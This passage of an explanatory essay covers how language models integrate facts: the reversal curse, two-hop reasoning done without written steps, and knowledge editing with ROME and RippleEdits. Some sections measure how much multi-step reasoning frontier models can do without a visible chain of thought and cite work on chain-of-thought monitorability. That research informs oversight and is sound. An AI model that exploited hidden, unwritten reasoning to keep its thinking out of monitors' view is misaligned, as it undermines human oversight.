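The researchers tested this by changing only how the model represents position. In sequences of ten tokens, a model that mixed position into the stored evidence answered 11.5% of reverse questions. The score was 43.1% with RoPE, the usual modern method, in which position affects only attention. It was 99.8% with ALiBi, which disturbs attention less when the order flips. A left-to-right model scored 0%. Among full-size models trained on parent–child facts in one direction, LLaDA answered 48.3% or 43.7% of reverse questions, depending on which direction it had learned, while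 Qwen-3.5-4B, a recent left-to-right model, answered 3% and 1%.

Masked training doesn't remove the problem, though, and part of what remains has little to do with direction. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B". It then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time and "Who is B's child?" 46.7% of the time. It scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", even though that question runs in the direction the model had learned. He and colleagues propose several causes, including that the model treats a name as separate pieces. Their remedy, which masks whole names and adds some reversed facts, raised the score on "Who is B's child?" by only three points.

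In the theory of masked training, "shared storage" means only that the number $Y_{A,B}$ serves both word orders when the model goes from $B$ to $A$. The link from $A$ to $B$ is a separate number, $Y_{B,A}$, which training strengthens when it blanks out $B$. On this account, a masked model that answers in both directions is like the toy memory with two entries.

### One representation for each entity

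Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, object to reverse training and masking for roughly this reason. They argue that these methods avoid the underlying problem because the model still doesn't store the two directions as a single fact. They trace the curse to the binding problem, a long-standing question in neuroscience and cognitive science about how a network combines information spread across it into a single concept.

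In their first experiment, Wang and Sun gave every entity and relation its own vector instead of a name. Ordinary transformers learned facts in both directions about one set of entities and in only one direction about another. The models did well on the missing reverse facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the entities had two-token names, accuracy fell to 0%.

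This result limits what follows from the theorems, which concern models that have never seen a reverse fact. Wang and Sun's models had seen thousands, about other entities, and could learn the rule from them. Kitouni and colleagues call the curse an inherent failure of next-token prediction, which seems too strong if ordinary models can learn to reverse facts once each entity has one fixed representation. But examples of reversal are not enough on their own, because Golovneva and colleagues included many in a test with multi-word names and standard training still scored 0%.

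Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why names cause trouble. The first is inconsistency. A transformer forms its representation of an entity it has just read in its lower layers and its representation of an entity it is about to name in its upper layers, and nothing in training makes the two match. The second is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another. Suppose two entities have representations $r_1$ and $r_2$, computed from patterns of activity $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the layer below. A training step of size $\eta$ on a loss $L$ changes the first by

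$$\Delta r_1 = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_1} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_2}.$$

The second term is interference. It vanishes only if the two patterns don't overlap, and people with similar names tend to produce overlapping patterns.

Their proposed architecture addresses each cause separately. To address inconsistency, it uses a design called JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), which predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, so an entity has the same representation when the model reads it and when it is the answer. This made reversal possible, but performance dropped as the network got deeper and could fall to near zero in deeper versions when 20 entities shared each first or last name. Adding a memory layer, which gives each name something close to its own slot, recovered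 much of the loss.

Of all the repairs, this comes closest to building in a single representation, but Wang and Sun had to specify in advance where each concept was in the sentence. Their memory layer also relies on every name belonging to exactly one concept, so it would interfere wherever one thing has two names. They say the underlying problems are far from solved.

### Do the repairs create one shared fact?

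Coda-Forno and colleagues made the most direct attempt to look inside a repaired model. They compared ordinary next-token training with a masked language model and a hybrid, in which a left-to-right model reads a copy of the fact with words blanked out and then predicts the complete fact. They used four sets of invented facts: simple relations among 1,000 entities, comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities, and a hierarchy of made-up categories.

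Models trained the ordinary way scored near 0% on reverse questions on all four sets. The table covers the three sets on which the researchers could also run a variant that never blanks out the source, meaning the entity that comes first in the forward fact.

| Facts | Masked language model | Hybrid | Either method, source never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
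| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the masked model learned something it could use in reverse only when it had to predict the source, even though it could always read the whole sentence in both directions. Similarly, for forward questions, when the researchers never blanked out the second entity, the masked model could not produce it even in the trained order, although it was visible in every training sentence. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that developers often train assistants only on the answers in a conversation. Information in the questions may therefore influence what a model says without becoming something it can produce.

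None of this settles how a model stores a fact once it can answer both ways. To investigate, they recorded the activity in the network's layers at the point where it was about to fill in the answer, first for a forward question and then for its reverse. They compared the two patterns $u$ and $v$ by their cosine distance,

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 0 if the patterns point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. If both questions drew on one shared fact, the two patterns should be closer together than those of unrelated facts. On average over 20 facts, they were far apart under both training methods, and in the masked model a fact's reverse looked much like an unrelated fact.

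Two patterns can be far apart and still have a regular connection. The model might, for instance, get from any fact to its reverse by the same step, in the way that some models of word meaning get from "king" to "queen" by roughly the step that leads from "man" to "woman". Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for such a step by subtracting patterns:

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = \text{fact}_1 - \text{reverse of fact}_1, \qquad \Delta_2 = \text{fact}_1 - \text{fact}_2.$$

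The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The probe did no better than chance on the hybrid when the second fact was unrelated to the first, and it mostly failed on the masked model when the second fact was about the same source. Neither model seemed to have a distinctive step for reversing a fact, and the researchers conclude that both behave as if they store the two directions as separate entries.

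This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. As they note, a linear probe can't detect a connection that is regular but nonlinear. The two measurements also disagree about whether facts about the same entity cluster more strongly in the hybrid, as the distances suggest, or in the masked model, as the probe suggests. In addition, the measurements capture activity, while the question is about storage. A model about to name a film must be in a different state from one about to name its director, even if both answers come from the same place in its weights. The comparison with unrelated facts helps, since a shared fact should produce some extra closeness, but it is hard to say how much.

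In another test, the repaired models never completed "glon are more dangerous than \_\_\_" with "femp", so they had learned more than that the two words go together. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that the masked model's behavior could count as proper generalization, however the model stores the facts.

A better test of storage would change a fact in one direction and check the other. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) reports that an edited Llama 3 model recalled 98.45% of its new facts in the edited direction and 0.88% in reverse. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes edits to diffusion models that also fail to reach the reverse question. A failed edit may only mean that the editing tool changed one route to a shared fact. It is harder to explain why an edit would carry over to the reverse question if the model stored each direction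 separately, and *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports edits that do carry over in models trained from scratch on networks of related facts. Shared storage therefore seems possible, even if the usual repairs don't produce it.

A model with two separate entries for each fact can pass the wording test on every fact it knows, as long as training has supplied both. If it turns out that someone else directed *A Journey Through Time*, a model with one shared entry needs only one correction, while a model with two may name the new director when asked about the film and still list the film when asked about Daphne Barrington. Correct answers in both directions are therefore weak evidence for premise 3 of the integrated-agent argument, which requires that what a system learns in one direction also reaches the other.

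## Combining two learned facts without writing out the steps

A two-hop question directly tests whether a model can combine two facts, because the answer to the first determines what to look up for the second. For example, which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died? Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Large language models know both facts, but hardly any text puts them together, so a model that answers correctly has probably combined them itself.

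In general, the first fact leads from an entity $e_1$ to an entity $e_2$, and the second leads from $e_2$ to $e_3$. The question names $e_1$ and asks for $e_3$ without mentioning $e_2$, which researchers call the bridge entity. In this example, the bridge entity is the number 86.

### Why the second lookup can come too late

Once a model has written that Tesla died at 86, it can look up element 86 as easily as if the user had typed the number. But if it has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups in one pass through the network.

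A transformer computes each token by passing numbers up through a stack of layers, of which the small model Llama 3 8B has 32. In the standard design, each layer runs once and sends its results only upward. There is some evidence that a model stores a fact mostly in a few neighboring layers. To answer the Tesla question in one pass, the network therefore has to recover the number 86 and then find the fact about element 86 in a later layer. If Tesla's age at death is in layer 20 and the atomic number of radon is in layer 10, layer 10 has already run by the time the network recovers the number.

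In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) work out how much harm this could do. If a model stored every fact once, in a random layer, two facts would be in the right order about half the time. They treat 50% as a lower bound, since a model may store some facts in several places. Extra copies of the second fact help because only one of them has to lie above the first fact. With $n$ copies at independent random depths, the order fails only if the first fact lies above all of them, so the probability of a usable order is

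$$1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

One copy gives 1/2, two give 2/3 and nine give 9/10. If order were the only obstacle, a model could get steadily better at two-hop questions just by storing more copies of its facts.

### Two invented facts

A correct answer to a question about the real world doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Asked who was married to the singer of "Imagine", a model could have memorized the answer from a web page or taken a shortcut, such as guessing from half of the question. Pretraining text is too large to rule out these explanations by searching it, so Balesni and colleagues used invented facts.

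They invented 693 triplets about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about these people, with 30 paraphrases of each. For 450 of the triplets, the training text also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without the intermediate step written out, so the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243, the training text included only the two single facts, in separate documents. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop questions for those 243 triplets.

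The models recalled the single facts perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Throughout training, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B assigned the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question in the test. As with reversed facts, there was no sign that the models had partly learned the answer.

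Storing the two facts in the wrong order across layers can't fully explain the failures, since that would affect only about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the layers above them, but the model still failed. They also trained the model to represent the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

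Their best guess is that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, Hay is an output, and the network only has to reach a state that produces the name. When the model learns where Hay was born, Hay is an input that the network reads in its first layers. A two-hop question requires the network to use the output state as an input, and the two may not match. Such a mismatch is also part of Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse. Writing out the intermediate step avoids it, because the model then reads the name as an input.

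### Facts learned side by side

Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts about each couple always shared a training document. It then answered two-hop questions at a rate above chance without writing anything out. But this may not be combination. Separate documents train the model on $\log p_\theta(e_2 \mid e_1)$ and $\log p_\theta(e_3 \mid e_2)$. A shared document that gives the facts in order also trains it on

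$$\log p_\theta(e_3 \mid e_1, e_2),$$

so the model predicts Showing while Russ is still in view, and can learn a direct link from one to the other. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. If it is right, the model has learned a third fact, and its success doesn't show that it can put the first two together.

The benefit also shrank when the researchers put facts about other couples between the two facts. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the right answers remained somewhat more probable than random ones. Extra details about the same couple, such as their heights, made little difference.

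The model could also answer some of these questions without fine-tuning if both facts were in the prompt, shuffled together with the facts from ten other triplets. In that case it didn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights.

Outside such experiments, developers usually join several documents into one long training sequence to save computation, a practice called packing. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested whether packing affects how well models can later use what they read. They trained small Llama and Gemma models further on Wikipedia articles, either one at a time or in groups drawn from the articles listed for the same question. Then they taught the models to answer questions that need more than one article, without access to the articles.

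Packing six articles into each training sequence, instead of one, raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 56.7% to 67.5% on one set of questions and from 62.3% to 79.2% on another. Four to six articles per sequence seemed to work best. With ten, Gemma 2 2B scored 57.7% on the first set, slightly below its 58.6% without packing.

The gains depended on two conditions, which the researchers tested on Gemma with pairs of articles. Most of the gain disappeared when the model could not attend from one article to the other. The pairs also had to change between passes through the data. Gemma scored 63.7% with new pairs in each pass but 57.0% with the same pairs every time, which was worse than with no packing. Prato and colleagues suspect that a model that always sees an article paired with the same other article has trouble recalling it in other contexts.

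They call the ability they measured "latent multi-hop reasoning", but use "latent" to mean that the facts come from memory. Their models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, and did worse if they skipped this step. The experiment is good evidence that packing helps models find the right articles in memory, but not that it helps them combine facts in a single pass.

### When the second fact is already familiar

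The clearest success in Balesni and colleagues' paper came from mixing invented and real facts. They taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person. The model had already learned facts about Scala, such as who created it, so they could ask who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite language, a question whose answer no training text could have contained.

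They repeated this with 17 small sets of invented facts. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps. Its recall of the real facts limited it to roughly 65%, so it reached a little under a third of what its knowledge allowed. This is still far better than the result with two invented facts, and it shows that a model of this size can combine facts it learned separately.

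Balesni and colleagues found the difference surprising and did not explain it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations. The training data included every individual fact. It also included worked two-hop examples, but these used only some of the facts (the "practiced" facts). The researchers then tested the model on new combinations.

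| First fact | Second fact | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect accuracy |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | Near chance |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Near chance |

The model had to practice only the second fact. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues went to the fifth layer, where the network had usually identified the bridge entity, and replaced its representation of that entity with one taken from a different fact that leads to the same entity. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, so it represented the entity consistently, and the first lookup was not the problem.

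The failure originated in the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer five, and the layers above only turn it into a word. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a linear formula could predict the network's final state from its state at layer five for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. Training on a single fact therefore doesn't train the upper layers to store it. A two-hop question requires the second fact to be stored there, because the bridge entity is only available once the lower layers have finished.

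Llama's result with Scala fits the second row of the table. The invented fact came first, and the fact about Scala came from pretraining, where it had probably appeared in many kinds of sentence, including some that required it as a second step. The couples fit the last row. Balesni and colleagues report that models succeed when one fact is natural, but they tested only the order with the invented fact first. Zhang and colleagues' account predicts that models would usually fail when a real fact comes first and an invented one second. If so, a model can use a newly learned fact as the first step and existing knowledge as the second, but it can't easily use the new fact as the second step.

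### Natural facts and newer models

Early tests on real facts gave very uneven results. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, from 2024, left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined facts they knew in 80% of cases when the entity linking the two facts was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

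Models have since improved a lot. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could correctly answer 60% of a set of two-hop questions like the one about Tesla, and 34% of three-hop questions, without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%, and memorized answers are an unlikely explanation for the higher scores because the questions linked facts that rarely occur together.

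The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include help from filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) added after the question.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain a recalled fact the way a chain of thought can. It does give the network more token positions at which to compute. In a standard transformer, it doesn't let results from later layers return to earlier ones, so it presumably helps by letting the network do more work in parallel.

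Models do much better when they can look up facts in parallel than when one lookup depends on the result of another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when it had to recall two numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the atomic number of an element, and add them. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it scored 7.3%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores were 89% and 36%. The network can look up both numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Opus 4.5 almost never failed on single facts, and it answered nearly 97% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first, so it failed because it usually couldn't do the second lookup in time, not because it lacked the facts.

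OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can follow much longer chains. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Replacing "Belgrade" with a description makes the question harder, and replacing part of that description with another description makes it harder still. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with 20 or 50 attempts at each version and no written reasoning.

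| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

These are all versions of one hand-written question, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what Astra can do. But the last two rows differ only in whether the model has to recall where Einstein was born, which Astra certainly knows, and adding that step cut the score by two thirds. Astra can do much more with its knowledge in one pass than earlier models could, but there is still a point at which it fails to use a very familiar fact.

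Broader tests show the same growth. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures reasoning without written steps by how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's time was about three minutes, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra also scored 100% on a test of chained lookups with up to ten steps, where GPT-5.5 scored 63%. That test measures how well a model can follow a chain, not how well it retrieves facts from its weights.

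In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also improve this ability.

### Integration or a second copy

A model could have become better at these questions in two ways. It might store each fact once, in a form that any step of its reasoning can use. Or it might store many facts twice, once in the lower layers for direct questions and again in higher layers for use as a second step. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of similar separate entries in models that could answer in both directions. It is hard to tell from scores on familiar facts which explanation is right, because a model that has read a fact in thousands of different sentences has had many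 chances to learn it in both roles.

Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer model clearly relied on storing facts twice. Their first repair supplied the missing second copy by training the upper layers separately on the unpracticed facts, with each fact presented as internal representations instead of words. Scores on the failing combinations rose substantially without any new two-hop examples.

The evidence from large models is mixed. Duplication would help explain why countries worked much better than years as bridge entities, since training data contains far more sentences about France than about 1847. It also predicts higher scores for better-known facts. On a selection of these, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in GPT-J and Llama 3, the final answer to a multi-hop question can become readable in an earlier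 layer than the bridge entity, which is hard to reconcile with the model looking up the two facts in sequence.

Some models do chain facts, though. Llama's answers about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen are hard to explain any other way, and Balesni and colleagues cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found circuits for two-step recall alongside circuits for shortcuts. But a network that gets from Nadia to Scala to Scala's creator in a single pass can still rely on a separate copy of the last fact.

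Zhang and colleagues' second repair comes closer to integration. They built a looped model, which runs the same layers twice, feeding the first run's output into the second. If a block has $L$ layers and stores a fact in layer $j$, the fact is available at depth $j$ and again at depth $L + j$. A first lookup at any depth $i \le L$ finishes before depth $L + j$, so it no longer matters which fact is stored in the earlier layer. The bridge entity also has to enter the second run in a form that the bottom layers can use, which removes the mismatch between output and input. The looped model succeeded on all four combinations, including those with an unpracticed second fact. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes another method, which trains a model's intermediate states directly and brings its two-hop accuracy close to that of written reasoning, even for facts learned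 in fine-tuning.

GPT-6 Astra may already be a looped transformer, according to a press report cited in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026). This would fit its unusual performance, especially since OpenAI has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model that runs its early layers twice gets a second chance to retrieve a fact, which may matter more than the total number of layers. But Astra probably also benefits from better pretraining, and its scores alone don't show how much looping and pretraining each contribute.

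The failures with invented facts are direct counterexamples to premise 3 of the integrated-agent argument, as applied to the models that Balesni and colleagues tested. Those models could state a fact perfectly and use it in written reasoning, but it had no detectable effect on an immediate answer that depended on it. These failures are weaker evidence about future systems than the reversal curse is. They seem to occur largely because a standard network uses each layer only once, and running layers in a loop changes that. A loop would not obviously fix the reversal curse, where the link from a film back to its director is missing.

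Astra's results can't show that the problem is gone, because they concern facts the model encountered in pretraining. A better test would teach a model like Astra an invented fact once, in a separate document, and then ask a question whose second step requires that fact. Correcting a fact the model already knows could also reveal a second copy of it, as it could when a fact is stored separately in each direction.

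## Edited facts and their consequences

When the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami, he changed his team, his league and the country he lived in, so a language model trained before the move was out of date on all three. Retraining a large model after every change like this would be far too expensive, so researchers developed knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained model, usually by a small targeted change to its weights. They call the other changes that should follow from an edit "ripple effects". Editing also lets researchers study integration, because they can change one fact and see which others change as a result.

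### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which is still a standard point of comparison. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-weight model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, then a third time with the noise kept but the original activity restored at a single point in the network.

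Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. The layers' feed-forward parts, which unlike attention process each token separately, accounted for most of the recovery. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

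ROME edits one matrix $W$ in one of these feed-forward parts. It treats $W$ as a linear associative memory that turns an entity's key $k$ into a value $Wk$, like the small memory used earlier to explain the reversal curse.

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The first step is to find the key $k_*$, the vector that reaches $W$ at the last token of "Space Needle". ROME averages it over 50 short random openings so that it doesn't depend on one sentence. The next step is to search for a new value $v_*$, a vector that makes the model complete the sentence about the tower's location with "Paris" when it replaces the matrix's usual output. The search penalizes vectors that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating it as the same kind of thing. The last step replaces $W$ with

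$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the new output and the old one. The matrix $C$ is $KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys of other things the layer has stored. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ turns the change away from directions that many keys share, which keeps the total disturbance to other stored values as small as possible. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that $W'k_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly. Since $\Lambda$ is a column and $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ is a row, their product has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of $\Lambda$.

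For any other key $k'$, the output changes by

$$W'k' - Wk' = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k' = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle. If it is 0.1 for some other landmark, the output for that landmark moves a tenth as far in the same direction. The formula does not depend on which facts imply which others. A question about which landmarks are in Paris starts from the key for Paris, and if $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k' = 0$ for that key, the layer's output for Paris does not change. Where two keys overlap, the output moves toward the Space Needle's new value, which is rarely the change that follows logically from the edit.

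Questions about the Space Needle itself all have nearly the same key, whether they concern its location, height or architect. The matrix's output therefore carries its height and architect along with its new location, and the penalty in the search for $v_*$ is almost the only thing that keeps the edit from changing those two facts. Later layers process this output further, so the formula doesn't determine the model's final answer. But it shows why an edit could fail to update related facts and also damage facts that should have stayed the same.

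ROME is very effective at changing the target fact. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the required answer 99.8% of the time after the edit.

### Six kinds of consequence

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a test that measures how editing one fact in a model affects related facts. The paper illustrates the test's six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

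| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
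| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. The paper's abstract reports 5,000 edits, but the three sets the paper describes add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are facts that people had recently added to Wikidata. The other 2,000 are false, half about randomly chosen entities and half about popular ones. Each edit has an average of about 19 to 27 test questions, depending on the set. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand, so missing knowledge of those facts can't explain a failure.

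They tested ROME along with MEMIT, which extends it to many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to adjust the weight changes. The table shows GPT-2 XL's percentage of correct answers on four of the criteria, averaged over the three sets.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
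| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Subject aliasing was much easier, with scores of at least 86.8% for every model and method, perhaps because an alias produces a key similar to the subject's. Preservation scores were erratic, with MEMIT scoring 100% on two of the sets and 20% on the other, though there was only about one preservation question for every two edits. ROME did better on larger models, but no combination of model and weight-editing method averaged more than 66% over the six criteria.

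When an edit failed to carry over to a related fact, the model usually stopped giving its old answer anyway. In a sample of 200 such failures after ROME edits to Meta's LLaMA (7 billion weights), the model gave its original answer in 20.5% of cases, a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and something wrong or irrelevant in the rest. This makes sense if most of the questions mention the edited subject. ROME ties the new value to the subject's key, so those questions would retrieve that value whether or not it helps.

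Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. GPT-3, which they could test only this way, averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% on the three sets. It did worst on logical generalization, scoring 31% to 69%, partly because it often declined to answer. These models could evidently infer many of the consequences that the weight edits had failed to produce.

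*MQuAKE* (2023) used longer chains of facts. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, nearly all the editing methods changed real-world facts almost perfectly. But the edited models did much worse than the original on multi-hop questions, and even worse when the researchers made hundreds or thousands of edits at once. Having the models reason in writing recovered a good part of the loss.

### The record in 2026

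Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, using edits from RippleEdits. For each edit, they assembled a set $R$ of related facts that should change and a set $S$ of nearby facts that should not. They then calculated two rates:

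$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{facts in } R \text{ with the correct new answer}}{\text{all facts in } R}, \qquad \text{NRR} = \frac{\text{facts in } S \text{ right before the edit and wrong after}}{\text{all facts in } S}.$$

The positive ripple rate (PRR) measures desirable propagation, and the negative ripple rate (NRR) measures unwanted disturbance. PRR averaged 62.5% and NRR averaged 64.7%, so a typical edit broke nearly two thirds of the nearby facts it should have left alone. AlphaEdit had the worst NRR, 71.2%, even though it confines its changes to directions that don't affect a general sample of protected keys. That protection evidently doesn't extend to the edited fact's close neighbors.

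The 62.5% isn't comparable with ROME's scores of 27% to 38% in the earlier table. ROME itself has a PRR of 60.5% in the new study, so the gap doesn't show that editing improved. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the sets of related facts, and PRR pools consequences that Cohen and colleagues scored separately. PRR also doesn't exclude failed edits or facts the model never knew. Subtracting NRR from 100 doesn't convert it into a 2023 score either, because a fact that the model already had wrong doesn't count as broken but still counts in the denominator.

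The study also provides some evidence for the account based on keys. Huang and colleagues grouped edits by the cosine similarity between the edited fact's key and its neighbors' keys. When the neighboring facts should have stayed the same, edits broke more of them the closer their keys were to the edited fact's key. When the neighboring facts should have changed, edits worked best if the keys were moderately close. Very close keys could worsen the results, apparently because the neighbor changed along with the edited fact when it needed a different answer. These are correlations, as the researchers say, but they are what one would expect from the formula for $k'$.

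Huang and colleagues' method raised the logical generalization score on Llama 3 8B to 72.1%, against 63.1% for the best alternative. It does so by listing a new fact's consequences in advance and editing those in too, and the other methods in this comparison were also given such lists. The scores therefore measure how well an editing method can install several related facts together, not whether a model edited with one new fact also learns its consequences.

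Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, edited one fact at a time in 120 cases from RippleEdits. After editing with ROME, Llama 2 7B gave the edited fact correctly 99% of the time but scored only 20% on Compositionality I and 4% on Compositionality II. Compositionality II questions name a different subject from the edited fact. For example, a question might name Paisley Park Records when the edited fact is about Prince, so the model must identify Prince internally before it can use the new fact. If it does so only after the edited layer has run, the edit can't help. Two-hop questions raise the same difficulty for facts learned in fine-tuning.

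In-context editing also did badly in this test, scoring 6% and 0% on the two kinds of composition. But it scored only 5% on aliases, where the "Imagine that" prompt had nearly always succeeded, so the low scores probably reflect the form of the prompt or the choice of cases more than an inability to draw the inferences.

Tests of the largest open models have been less informative. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaEdit to 13 models with up to 123 billion weights. They report that edits often spread too far, and that edited models could give contradictory answers about a fact and its inverse. But accuracy on their four-option questions was mostly between 20% and 35%, and guessing would give 25%, so it is hard to know how much the models learned from the edits. Outside researchers can't try these methods on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, because the methods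 require access to the weights.

### Gradients and negation

A more general explanation doesn't depend on ROME's choice of layer. The gradient of a fact's log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the gradients for facts $x$ and $y$, a small training step of size $\eta$ along $g_x$ changes the log-probability of $y$ by about

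$$\eta\, g_x^\top g_y = \eta\,\lVert g_x\rVert\,\lVert g_y\rVert \cos(g_x, g_y).$$

If the gradients are perpendicular, learning $x$ does nothing for $y$, however obvious the inference from one to the other.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this cosine for facts in RippleEdits and compared it with the success of ROME and MEMIT edits. The correlation was as high as 0.85. They note that they have not shown that similar gradients cause successful ripples. The approximation above would also hold for any system that changes by small steps, so some correlation is unsurprising. The more interesting result is that the gradients match the logical relations between facts poorly.

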